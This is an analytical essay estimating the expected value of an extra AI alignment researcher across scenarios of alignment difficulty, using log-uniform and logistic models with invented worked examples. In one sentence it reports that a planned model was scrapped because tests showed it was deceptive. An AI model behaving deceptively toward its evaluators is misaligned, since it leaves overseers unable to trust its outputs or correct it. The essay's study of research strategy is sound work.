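# The expected value of one more alignment researcher when the difficulty of alignment is uncertain

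## The sum that values a researcher, and the terms in it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It matters most for systems more capable than the people overseeing them, because a flaw in such a system's goals could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future.

The value of one more alignment researcher depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody knows. An extra researcher has little left to fix if the methods companies already use are nearly enough, and little chance of fixing anything if no method could ever be enough. One simple way to estimate the researcher's value despite this uncertainty is to list the possible levels of difficulty, multiply the probability of each by the difference the researcher would make there, and add up the products.

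### Why difficulty comes as a range of scenarios

The alignment of the systems that matter most here is hard to judge in advance, in large part because those systems don't exist yet. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from the company that makes the Claude models, uses chess to explain the worry. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's, and people overseeing a much more competent AI system would be in the novice's position.

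Expert opinion does little to narrow down p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts it at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, regards any figure as a wild guess and thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Experience with recent models hasn't settled how hard alignment is either. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes large improvements during 2025 on automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Simple additions to the training often fixed a fault. But Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, adds that people can still read and understand what today's models do, and that nobody has solved the problem for models whose actions people can't follow. In *Alignment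 remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees that current models are pretty well aligned but sees little evidence so far against alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* is named after a view held by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It appeared a week after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed the model was deceptive.

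Two publications of 2023 set out the difficulty of alignment as a range. In the earlier one, from March, Anthropic cut the spectrum from very easy to impossible into three:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. The company names reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI supplies much of the feedback under written principles.
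- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, and a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than humans, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic thinks safety research is most likely to have an outsized effect in the intermediate scenarios. In the optimistic ones catastrophe is unlikely anyway, and in the pessimistic ones research probably can't reduce the risk much, so the aim there is to gather evidence and raise the alarm. This account already contains most of the model, with some probability for each scenario and a separate judgement about how much research can change within it, but Anthropic didn't put numbers on either.

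The second publication was a chart that Chris Olah, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted in June 2023. Its horizontal axis shows the difficulty of alignment, marked trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP (a famously hard question in theoretical computer science) and impossible. Curves above the axis show how much probability different camps give to each level. In *On optimism and pessimism*, Haggstrom (2024) takes the chart to mean that uncertainty about the difficulty is so large that people should hold a probability distribution over the whole scale, and that narrowing this distribution is itself valuable because the right kind of work depends on how hard alignment is.

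Olah also described safety work as eating marginal probability. In this picture, the field starts at the easy end of the difficulty axis and works towards the hard end. Each advance makes another strip of the axis survivable, and the gain is the probability in that strip. Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, turns this into a rule of thumb that any method beyond the present margin of safety research deserves support if it would reduce the risk in some scenarios and would otherwise go undone.

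It is less clear what the axis measures. Some people read it as total effort; one commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* suggests crudely relabelling it in person-hours. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tried something similar, using rough estimates from language models. It puts steam engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and rocketry up to the end of Apollo at about 3.5 million. P vs NP is to the right of Apollo on the chart, but its estimate is only 6,000 to 60,000. The estimates are very loose, but not loose enough to explain such a large reversal. The post concludes that past Apollo the axis tracks the need for a new idea rather than effort, and that money and people can't reliably produce one.

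Martin sorts scenarios by the kind of technique that would suffice, from no special effort at the first level, through oversight with AI assistance and tools for reading a model's internals, to an entirely new paradigm at the ninth and impossibility at the tenth. Commenters dispute the order of the levels. One likes the scale as a teaching aid but doubts that it clears up much confusion about AI systems themselves, and compares using it that way to doctors guessing how curable and how common each disease is before they understand disease. Martin replies that the scale suits people who plan strategy and isn't meant to classify the problem in a fundamental way for researchers. That defence seems fair here too, because valuing a researcher requires scenarios in which their work would make different amounts of difference, and a crude sorting can supply the scenarios, though not the amounts.

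### The terms

A *difficulty scenario* is one of several mutually exclusive possibilities for how hard alignment is. Three are enough here: easy, intermediate and hard. They follow Anthropic's division, except that the hard scenario allows some chance of success, while Anthropic's pessimistic scenarios allow almost none.

A person's *credence* in a scenario is the probability they assign to it, written p_i for scenario i.

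The *success probability* of a scenario is the chance, if that scenario is true, that advanced AI arrives without an existential catastrophe from misalignment. It is different from the credence. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives reasons why the success probability would be below 1 even when alignment is easy. For instance, a developer who fears a competitor might rush to superintelligence and skip even the easy work. Or a method might work on one model and fail on the next for a reason that a little tinkering would fix if there were time. The post puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to stronger systems. Hubinger is more confident about easy worlds but agrees that developers could still fail in one. So a researcher has something to improve even in the easy scenario.

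The *marginal effect*, Δ_i, is the probability of success in scenario i with one more researcher minus the probability without them. Someone who finishes a piece of work a month before a colleague would have finished it has a small marginal effect, however good the work. Δ_i depends on how much work is already under way, but for now we treat the marginal effects as inputs.

Effects this small can be measured in *microdooms*. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. Because the definition of success assumes that advanced AI arrives, raising the probability of success by one in a million averts exactly one microdoom from misalignment.

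A single p(doom) figure can't replace these terms. Suppose one person thinks alignment will either succeed or fail whatever anyone does, with even odds of each. Another thinks alignment is moderately difficult, with a 50% chance of success that more work would raise. Both will report a p(doom) of 50%, but the first should see no point in hiring another researcher, while the second may see a great deal.

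### Why the terms add up

The expected value of an action, in the standard definition that Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* gives, is the sum of the values of its possible consequences, each weighted by its probability. For a researcher, with success as the only thing of value, that comes to:

**value of one more researcher = Σ p_i × Δ_i**

The sign Σ means "add over all the scenarios". The formula follows from ordinary probability. If exactly one scenario is true, and s_i is the probability of success in scenario i, the overall chance of success is the sum of p_i × s_i. Adding a researcher changes each s_i to s_i + Δ_i but leaves the credences p_i the same, because hiring somebody doesn't alter how hard the problem was to begin with. The overall chance of success therefore changes by the sum of p_i × Δ_i.

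The scenarios must exclude each other, or the sum counts some gains twice. Listing "alignment is of intermediate difficulty" and "alignment requires reading models' internals" as separate scenarios would be a mistake, for example, because both could be true. The scenarios must also cover every possibility, so that the credences add to 1. If one is missing, the sum leaves out whatever the researcher would have achieved in it.

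The number of scenarios can be chosen for convenience. Anthropic splits the intermediate range into medium-easy cases, where improving current techniques achieves a lot, and medium-hard ones, where success may depend on understanding what goes on inside a model. Splitting a scenario leaves the total unchanged as long as the effect assigned to the whole scenario was the probability-weighted average of the effects in its parts.

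### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the sum behaves. Suppose a person has credences of 0.5 in the easy scenario, 0.3 in the intermediate one and 0.2 in the hard one. Suppose also one more researcher would avert 5 microdooms if alignment is easy, 60 if it is intermediate and 10 if it is hard.

| Scenario | Credence (p_i) | Marginal effect (Δ_i), in microdooms | Contribution (p_i × Δ_i), in microdooms | Share of the total |
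|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 11% |
| Intermediate | 0.3 | 60 | 18 | 80% |
| Hard | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 9% |
| All | 1.0 | | 22.5 | 100% |

The researcher is worth 22.5 microdooms, or roughly a 1 in 44,000 chance of making the difference between catastrophe and success. Published estimates for alignment researchers are broadly similar, though they also come from rough models.

The easy scenario is the most likely, but it accounts for only about a ninth of the researcher's expected value. The intermediate scenario accounts for four fifths because the researcher has a much larger effect there. Using only the effect in the easy scenario, on the grounds that alignment is probably easy, would value the researcher at 5 microdooms, less than a quarter of the correct figure. An estimate based only on the intermediate scenario, where the work matters most, would be too high, at 60 microdooms.

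The pattern also holds across a fair range of credences. If 0.2 of credence moves from the intermediate scenario to the easy one, leaving them at 0.1 and 0.7, the total falls by about half, to 11.5 microdooms, and the intermediate scenario still supplies 6 of them. These results depend on the assumed gap between 60 and 5.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

The sum directly gives the expected value of one more researcher, given the credences and the effects. That value bears on whether to pay a salary or change careers.

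To choose between agendas (lines of research), a researcher has to compute the sum separately for each one, because each has its own set of effects. Suppose the 5, 60 and 10 microdooms belong to the researcher's first agenda, and an alternative would avert 40, 10 and 10. The alternative is worth 20 + 3 + 2 = 25 microdooms, so it is the better choice, even though the largest single effect, the 60 microdooms in the intermediate scenario, belongs to the first agenda. The 80% in the table is that scenario's share of the first agenda's value, so it doesn't imply that the researcher should pick work aimed at the intermediate scenario.

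*Credence weighting* means dividing a field's researchers among the scenarios in proportion to the credences. With the example's credences, a field of 100 people would have 50 working on the easy scenario, 30 on the intermediate and 20 on the hard. This division ignores the marginal effects, which are half of the formula. Nothing in the sum so far supports it, even though it seems to take every possibility as seriously as it deserves.

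The table alone can't settle the third question in any other way either, because it gives only the effect of adding one more researcher to the people already at work. If everyone moved to the intermediate scenario because 60 is the largest number in the column, the number would not stay at 60 for long. Dividing a field requires knowing how the effects change as people arrive, which the table doesn't show.

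Anthropic's "portfolio approach" calls for a research programme that covers all its scenarios. Anthropic justifies its emphasis on the intermediate scenarios by the effect that research is likely to have there. It gives no credences for dividing research among the scenarios, so the approach is not credence weighting, though it can sound like it.

### What the sum leaves out

The sum measures changes in the chance of success but doesn't measure how good success would be. A complete calculation would multiply each term by the value of the future that the researcher helps to save. If that value is the same in every scenario, it cancels from any comparison between two pieces of alignment work. An agenda worth 25 microdooms then beats one worth 22.5 whether the future holds eight billion lives or vastly more. The value doesn't cancel when the alternative is something like malaria prevention, which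 people don't measure in microdooms. The sum also omits salaries and side benefits, such as the earlier arrival of useful AI that Anthropic expects from alignment work in optimistic scenarios.

The value of the saved future may differ between scenarios, as it seems to for a related question. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, defines its scenarios by when AI comes to do all AI research and development. It otherwise uses the same kind of sum, multiplying the probability of each scenario by the impact within it. To get the impact, it multiplies any reduction in the risk of AI takeover by the value of the future without a takeover. The note puts that value 30 to 50% higher if full automation arrives by 2035 than if it arrives by 2027, mainly because a very early arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. At the top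 of that range, averting one percentage point of risk in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as averting 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

The value of the future may vary less with the difficulty of alignment than with timing. Martin argues that once an aligned and transformative AI exists, the risk of people misusing it doesn't depend on how hard it was to align, which would support treating the value as constant. But a harder problem might coincide with slower progress and give institutions more time to prepare, in which case the future saved in a harder scenario would be worth somewhat more. A difference of the size that Forethought estimates would change the example only slightly. If the future were worth 50% more in the intermediate scenario than in the other two, that scenario's share of the total would rise from 80% to 86%.

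## How added work changes the chance of success when difficulty is unknown

The sum Σ p_i × Δ_i is only as reliable as the marginal effects in it, which so far have been guesses. To estimate one, we need to know how the chance of success rises with the amount of work a field does. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a simple account of this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014).

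### A threshold in an unknown place

In this model, a problem's difficulty D is the amount of work needed to solve it. A field succeeds completely if it does at least D units of work and gets nothing otherwise. Once D is known, a graph of success against work is a single step at D. The graph becomes a gradual slope only because nobody knows D in advance, so the chance of success is an average over all the places where the step could be.

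The model suits one-off problems that don't resemble anything people have solved before. Giving a laptop to every child is hard, but people can estimate the resources required fairly well. They can't do so even to within a factor of ten for a fusion reactor or a proof of the Goldbach conjecture. Another of Cotton-Barratt's examples was writing down a concrete description of human values. Breaking such a problem into parts and timing the first few doesn't improve the estimate much, because one of the remaining parts may hold nearly all the difficulty.

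Calculating the chance of success requires a probability distribution for D. Cotton-Barratt suggests a *log-uniform prior*, which gives every doubling of the required work the same probability, between a lower bound x and an upper bound y. He reasons that someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude should spread their belief smoothly over a logarithmic scale, and that a uniform distribution on that scale is a tolerable approximation to any smooth, wide, single-peaked one. In his illustration, the approximation is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two across the middle of the range. The range needs bounds because the probabilities of infinitely many equally likely doublings can't add up to 1.

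### From the box to the formulas

On a scale of natural logarithms the box runs from ln x to ln y. Its width is ln(y/x), and its height is 1/ln(y/x), since its area must be 1. A field that does z units of work in total succeeds if D is no more than z, so its chance of success is the share of the box to the left of ln z:

**chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)**

The slope of this curve at z gives the effect of a little more work:

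**extra chance of success from one more unit = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))**

Both formulas hold only for z between x and y. In that range, each doubling of total work raises the chance of success by the same amount, ln 2 / ln(y/x), which is why people speak of logarithmic returns. (With an S-shaped logistic curve, doublings would instead add most when the chance of success is near 50%.) Each additional year of work adds less than the one before, because it is a smaller proportion of the total.

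When there is a deadline, z is all the work that the field will have done by then, including work that hasn't started yet. For *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked researchers at his institute how much more AI safety work there would be in total if human-level AI came in 20 to 70 years rather than within 20. Five answers ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much, with a median of 10. At the median, a year of equally relevant work would raise the chance of success ten times as much if AI came within 20 years as if it came in the later period.

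### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose researchers expect to have done 10,000 person-years of alignment work by the time advanced AI arrives, and solving alignment could take anywhere from 1,000 to 1,000,000 person-years. The ratio of the upper end of that range to the lower end, y/x, is 1,000, and ln 1,000 is about 6.9.

If the work needed is log-uniformly distributed between 1,000 and 1,000,000 person-years, and 10,000 person-years are done by the deadline, the chance of success is ln 10 / ln 1,000, or one third. There are about ten doublings between 1,000 and 1,000,000, so each doubling of the work done adds about 10 percentage points. One more person-year adds 1/(10,000 × 6.9), which is 14.5 in a million, or 14.5 microdooms. A 20-year career adds about 290 microdooms, or a 1 in 3,500 chance of making the difference, if all of it comes before the deadline and none of it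 displaces anybody else's work.

That is far more than the 22.5 microdooms for the hypothetical researcher in the scenario table. The two figures would match if the researcher added only about a year and a half of work to the field's total, which isn't absurd for someone who takes a job that another good candidate would have filled.

Summing over scenarios gives the same figure. Splitting the range at 10,000 and 100,000 gives an easy, an intermediate and a hard scenario, each covering one factor of ten and so each with a credence of one third. The field succeeds without the newcomer if alignment is easy and fails even with them if it is hard, so the extra work can cross the threshold only in the intermediate scenario. The career adds about 870 microdooms in that scenario, which comes to 290 when multiplied by its one-third credence.

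A scenario's *success curve*, f_i, gives the probability of success for each total amount of work. The marginal effect Δ_i is roughly the slope of that curve at the total the field will reach, multiplied by the work the researcher adds. In the pure threshold model, the easy and hard curves are flat at that point, so the small effects of 5 and 10 microdooms in the earlier table must come from something the threshold model leaves out, such as the chance of mishandling an easy problem.

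The answer also depends on how wide the range of difficulty is. The field's total is 10,000 person-years in every row here.

| Range of difficulty, in person-years | Chance that the field succeeds | Value of a 20-year career, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 20,000 | 50% | 1,440 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 50% | 430 |
| 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 33% | 290 |
| 100 to 10,000,000 | 40% | 170 |
| 1,000 to 1,000,000,000 | 17% | 145 |

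The top two rows have the same chance of success, but the career is worth more than three times as much in the one with the narrower box. A wider box is lower, so less of the probability lies within reach of any one person. Widening the box matters less when it is already wide. Raising the upper bound from a million to a billion only halves the value of the career, because the value depends on the logarithm of the bound. In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt considers this lucky, since the upper bound involves the most guesswork. He expects the logarithm to shift the final answer by no more than about a factor of ten.

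### Learning from failure so far

A field that has already done some work without success has learned something about D. In the simplest case it has learned only that D is larger than the work done so far, so it cuts off the left-hand part of the box and scales up what remains. If z units have failed, then

**extra chance of success from the next unit = 1 / (z × ln(y/z))**

This is larger than before, since ln(y/z) is smaller than ln(y/x). Suppose the field in the example has done half of its 10,000 person-years of work without finding a solution. The difficulty now lies between 5,000 and 1,000,000. The chance of success by the deadline drops from 33% to 13%, but the value of the extra career rises from 290 to about 380 microdooms, because the failure has ruled out the easiest cases, in which the field would have succeeded without the newcomer.

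A different starting point gives nearly the same result. Someone who claims no knowledge at all of the scale of a problem might want a prior that looks the same at every scale, which means a power law. After z units of failed work it becomes a Pareto distribution, and the next unit has a chance of success of

**α / z**

where α says how quickly the tail thins out. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had proposed a Pareto distribution for predicting when general AI will come into view, in *Predicting AGI*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The factor 1/z appears again. For a field that has done 10,000 person-years and puts the upper bound at 1,000,000, the box matches a Pareto distribution with an α of about 0.22. The chance that the next doubling succeeds is then 15% with the box and 14% with the Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt prefers the box because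 people can form a view about an upper bound more easily than about α. The Pareto version also implies that the problem certainly has a solution and that the solution might turn up at any minute, and few people believe either of those about alignment.

Ruling out low difficulties because alignment is still unsolved makes sense only if the field would recognise success, which is doubtful since the systems that matter most don't exist yet. The update also treats all work as interchangeable. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026), an economics paper, drops that assumption. In its model, a solver thinks up approaches, each of which may be valid or flawed, and a valid approach yields a breakthrough sooner if the problem is easy. When an approach fails, the solver can't tell whether it was flawed or the problem is hard. The best policy is then to alternate between new approaches and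 old ones, whereas a solver who knew the difficulty would do best never to return to an abandoned approach.

Spending 5,000 person-years on a flawed approach would be weak evidence of how much work a valid one needs. Because alignment research has changed its methods so often, the rise from 290 to 380 microdooms is at best a rough guide.

### The trouble with a single best guess

People often reason with a single estimate of a problem's difficulty instead of a range. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (Fin Moorhouse, 2024) describes a common argument for joining a cause: the problem matters enormously, the world seems likely to fall just short of solving it, and a determined push would close the gap, so nearly all the value of a solution depends on joining the push.

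In the example, someone whose best guess for the difficulty was 10,010 person-years would expect the field to reach 10,000 without them, add a 20-year career and conclude that they had turned failure into success. They would credit themselves with a million microdooms instead of 290. Even doubling the field's total would raise the chance of success by only 10 percentage points. Moorhouse doesn't think people often make the mistake this openly, but he worries that some overestimate the chance that they or their community will decide the outcome, particularly on AI. He recommends a "moderate fatalism" in which people accept that they probably won't decide the outcome and do the work anyway, because the small chance that they will justifies it.

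Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that a point estimate can also make joining the field look worse than it is. Someone whose best guess was 50,000 person-years would expect the field to fail with or without them, and would value their contribution at zero. The spread-out estimate still gives 290 microdooms, because the problem may be easier than their best guess. Moorhouse agreed that he should have made this point.

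This second error may well be the more common one among people who are pessimistic about alignment. If difficulty is treated as a single known number, added work either decides whether alignment succeeds or makes no difference, and for most numbers it makes no difference.

### Sooner, or more likely

Cotton-Barratt's other reply was about what extra work achieves. People will probably solve most solvable research problems eventually, so one more researcher usually brings the solution forward and seldom turns permanent failure into success. His follow-up post works this out for a field that grows steadily. If the field does R units of work a year and a solution is worth B a year, one more unit is worth roughly

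**p × B / (R × ln(y/z))**

where z is the work so far and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. Take fusion, with $5 billion of resources a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and even odds of success by the time people have put in a hundred times as much as they have so far. Each extra dollar then returns about $22. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* warns that this version fits only problems that people might plausibly solve within a decade or two.

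Problems with a deadline are the exception, and alignment seems to be one of them, since a method is no use if it arrives after an uncontrollable system. Moorhouse answered that he had meant solving a problem by a certain date or before some other event.

With a deadline, the two views give the same number. Suppose the field in the example does 1,000 person-years of work a year as the deadline approaches. The extra 20 person-years bring the solution forward by a fiftieth of a year, or about a week. That week matters only if the solution would otherwise have missed the deadline by less than a week, and the chance of that is again 290 in a million. Nobody knows when the deadline for alignment is, but this only spreads the benefit across the possible dates, since the extra week could matter at any of them.

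### Where logarithmic returns fail

The log-uniform prior describes the beliefs of someone who knows almost nothing about the problem. People who know more should use what they know, and Cotton-Barratt gives two cases where doing so changes the curve.

Some tasks have a known minimum amount of work. If a task includes 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work plus a part of unknown difficulty, nobody can finish it with less than 1,000, and the chance of success may rise sharply just above that figure. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) gives the Covid vaccine as an example. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved nothing directly, since neither sum could pay to distribute vaccines to billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal.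 Alignment could have a similar minimum if making a system safe takes a lot of routine testing and repair regardless of the underlying idea. Early work that falls short of the minimum could still help by attracting the people who will do the rest.

In the opposite case, a slow, dull method is certain to succeed after 100,000 units of work, and the only uncertainty is whether a quicker one exists. The probability of success rises roughly logarithmically with added work until just before 100,000 units, then jumps to 1. This case matters less for alignment, which has no agreed method of this kind.

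A problem may also have no solution at all. In the comments on his 2014 post, Cotton-Barratt accounts for this by multiplying the value of work on the problem by the chance that a solution exists. If that chance is 70%, the 290 microdooms become about 200. Failure should lower the 70%, but slowly. In the example, it would still be about 64% after 5,000 person-years without success. Kwa adds a related case, in which a solution may exist but nobody has a plan of attack, as with teleportation. One of his commenters quotes MIRI's view that there is no promising angle of attack on the core of the alignment problem. For anyone who shares that view, the example's 10 percentage points per doubling, also Kwa's baseline for an ordinary problem, is much too high.

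Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, denies that there is a threshold to cross and concludes that safety is a continuing task. He argues that human values don't define one fixed target, that the target moves as AI changes society, and that nobody can guarantee a system's behaviour in open-ended use. For the last point, he cites proofs that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program meets an alignment requirement on every input.

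The proofs concern the worst case, as Großmann says, and avoiding an existential catastrophe doesn't require a certificate for every possible input. The threshold can still be defined as the amount of work that makes catastrophe unlikely. His point about continuing work is harder to accommodate because the formulas include only the field's accumulated work. If each new generation of systems needs fresh safety work, the field's yearly capacity may matter more than that total.

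### How much work alignment might take

The range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 person-years was invented, but there has been at least one serious attempt to replace it with evidence. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* adds up the work done on alignment since 2001, again using estimates from language models, and examines how far steam engine safety and rocketry had come after the same amount of work.

The total for alignment comes to between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000. The range is wide partly because the models' estimates differed. One of Claude's was 5,300 to 8,700 and one of ChatGPT's was 12,000 to 26,000, and the author couldn't find a clear reason for the gap.

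| Work done, in person-years | Steam engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870: safety valves and much of thermodynamics in place, 75–88% of the work still to do | 1945: V-2 rockets with a range of 200 miles |
| 10,000 | 1880 to 1890: close to done | About 1950: US teams starting to design an improved V-2 |
| 27,000 | 1895 or later: almost done, or past it | 1954: a US test missile has flown 200 miles, with a Moon landing still 15 years away |

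The post rates alignment as less advanced than steam engine safety was at the same stage, but more advanced than rocketry was. That would make it a bigger job than steam engine safety and probably a smaller one than Apollo, unless it depends on a new idea. The post's guess is that alignment is 10 to 20% done and that the field won't finish in time at its present rate.

The comparison rests on one person's sense of how well alignment is going, and the historical figures mix very different kinds of work. Boiler inspectors, for example, make up about two thirds of the steam estimate. Still, the guess can illustrate the effect of using a point estimate of difficulty. If 10,000 person-years are 10 to 20% of the job, the whole job takes 50,000 to 100,000. A field that expected to reach 30,000 by the deadline would be certain to fail, and another researcher would be worth nothing.

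That conclusion fails once we account for the uncertainty in the post's own figures. If the lowest estimate of past work is 20% of what is needed, the total is 18,000 person-years. If the highest estimate is 10% of what is needed, the total is 270,000. With a log-uniform prior over that range, a field that reached 30,000 person-years would have a 19% chance of success, and a 20-year career would add about 250 microdooms. That is close to the 290 of the invented example, partly because the effects of a larger total and a narrower range happen to offset each other.

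Work by AI systems could change these figures more than any refinement of the history. The post suggests that AI that is nearly aligned and nearly as capable as a human expert might contribute millions of person-years of work in a few years, with people planning and checking it. In the invented example, if AI raised the total work before the deadline from 10,000 to 100,000 person-years, the chance of success would double to 67% and a human career would be worth a tenth as much, 29 microdooms. If each researcher also directed AI systems that multiplied their own output by ten, that gain would offset the drop in the value of a career. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether human supervision limits how much alignment work AI can do, and the post predicts that such work will need a great deal of supervision.

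### When enough work still isn't enough

All of this assumes that a field succeeds if it does enough work. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes that assumption using the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Earlier steam machines were stationary and needed no brakes. Cugnot left brakes out of his vehicle and allegedly drove it into a wall. The post then describes a hypothetical builder of the same vehicle who knows that any serious mistake will be fatal. The engineering is no harder, but this builder cannot learn from a crash.

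Several commenters disagree. One takes Chris Olah's steam engine case to describe a world where developers don't have to get everything right on the first try, because each system is much like the last. New faults could appear at any step, but that doesn't make them likely. Another says that if today's methods fail on a superintelligence, then alignment was harder than the steam engine case.

The second commenter seems right about methods that stop working. In the threshold model, D is the work needed to make the final system safe, so it includes any extra work on making methods carry over. The other risk in the post is that a developer in a race might skip methods that already exist. D doesn't cover this risk, because the catastrophe could still happen after the field had done all the necessary research.

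There is some evidence that developers fall short of their own safety commitments. According to the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with a cybersecurity rating that should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the company's own framework. OpenAI announced the safeguards in the introduction to its safety report but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the required standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Neither source shows what a company would do with a system it believed could cause a catastrophe, when it would have much stronger reasons for caution. But they make it hard to assume that every developer would use every available method.

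The simplest correction is to multiply the chance of success by u, the probability that developers use a sufficient method if one exists. The post's 10% risk of extinction in the easy case suggests a u of 0.9. In the example, multiplying by 0.9 lowers the chance of success from 33% to 30% and the value of the career from 290 to 260 microdooms.

The correction is small, but it suggests that raising u would also help. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 would avert about 3,300 microdooms, as many as 13 such careers spent on finding a solution. Laws and public pressure might raise u. Technical work might too, because a developer in a hurry is more likely to skip a method that takes six months than one that takes a week. A researcher who makes a known method that much faster to use could avert a catastrophe in the easy scenario, where added work would make no difference under the threshold model alone.

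## Why work may count most in scenarios near even odds

In the pure threshold model, success is certain in the easy scenario and impossible in the hard one. Few people are that sure about either. A common way to allow for this uncertainty is to use an S-shaped curve for the probability of success, nearly flat at the bottom and the top and steep in between. On this curve, extra work does the most good where success and failure are about equally likely, just as a vote matters most in a close election.

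Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this argument about alignment in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). The post is mostly about why people assume the worst. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong, another safety researcher, with separating two easily confused questions: whether things will go badly, and whether to concentrate on the cases where they do. The S-shaped curve is relevant only to the second question.

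### The slope of a logistic curve

Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success is a logistic function of alignment progress minus the difficulty of the problem. With w for progress and d for difficulty, that means

**s = 1 / (1 + e^(d − w))**

The chance of success, s, is 50% when progress equals difficulty. One more unit of progress always multiplies the odds, s/(1 − s), by e, which is about 2.7. How much that adds to the probability depends on the starting point, because the slope of the curve is proportional to

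**s × (1 − s)**

This comes to 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 at either 1% or 99%. The same progress is therefore worth about 25 times as much at even odds as at either of those extremes.

The sum also depends on the credence in each scenario. Suppose someone has 96% credence in a scenario where success is 99% likely and 4% in one with even odds. For each unit of progress, the likely scenario contributes 0.96 × 0.0099, or 0.0095, while the unlikely one contributes slightly more, 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.0100.

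The even-odds scenario's advantage is much smaller when the outcome in the likely scenario is less certain. The table gives the credence at which the two scenarios contribute equally, assuming they are the only possibilities and a researcher makes the same progress in both.

| Chance of success in the more likely scenario | Slope there | Credence at which an even-odds scenario matters as much |
|---|---|---|
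| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 39% |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 26% |
| 95% or 5% | 0.0475 | 16% |
| 99% or 1% | 0.0099 | 3.8% |
| 99.9% or 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.4% |

The invented effects of 5, 60 and 10 microdooms fit a logistic curve. If one more researcher adds 0.00024 units of progress in every scenario, the curve gives these effects when the chance of success is about 98% in the easy scenario, 50% in the intermediate one and 4% in the hard one, or 65% overall.

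That 98% matters a great deal. One estimate mentioned earlier put the risk of extinction at about 10% even if alignment is easy. With a 90% chance of success in the easy scenario, the same progress would avert about 22 microdooms there instead of 5, and the easy scenario would supply 35% of the researcher's value instead of 11%. (This assumes that the progress is of a kind that reduces the remaining risk. If the risk comes from developers skipping known methods, a new method may not help.)

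### Aiming away from what you expect

Shlegeris observes that many prominent alignment researchers put the probability of doom well below 50%, and that they often work on scenarios worse than they expect. People who put it above 50% should instead aim at scenarios better than they expect. He finds the optimists' reasoning common among people who work on catastrophic biological risks too.

One commenter's example supports the advice to work on scenarios near even odds, although the commenter thought the advice was the wrong way round. In the example, someone puts the chance of doom at 99%, but at only 50% if AI systems turn out to learn the same basic concepts as people. That person should work on the scenario where AI systems do learn those concepts. The logistic curve is "a moderating force", as the commenter puts it, because it moves both optimists and pessimists towards scenarios near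 even odds.

How far they should move depends on their credences. An optimist might have 90% credence in a scenario where success is 95% likely and 10% in a surprisingly bad one with even odds. The first scenario contributes 0.043 and the second 0.025, so the first, which the optimist expects, is still the better target. This optimist should aim at the second only if success in the first is more than 95% likely, or if the second is more than 10% likely.

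### Where humanity is on the curve

Shlegeris took the idea from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, hardly thinks about security. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, and argues that raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good.

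Coral answers that hard work multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against a project are 1,000,000 to 1, some very tactful advice might cut them to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If a project starts with a 15% chance, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

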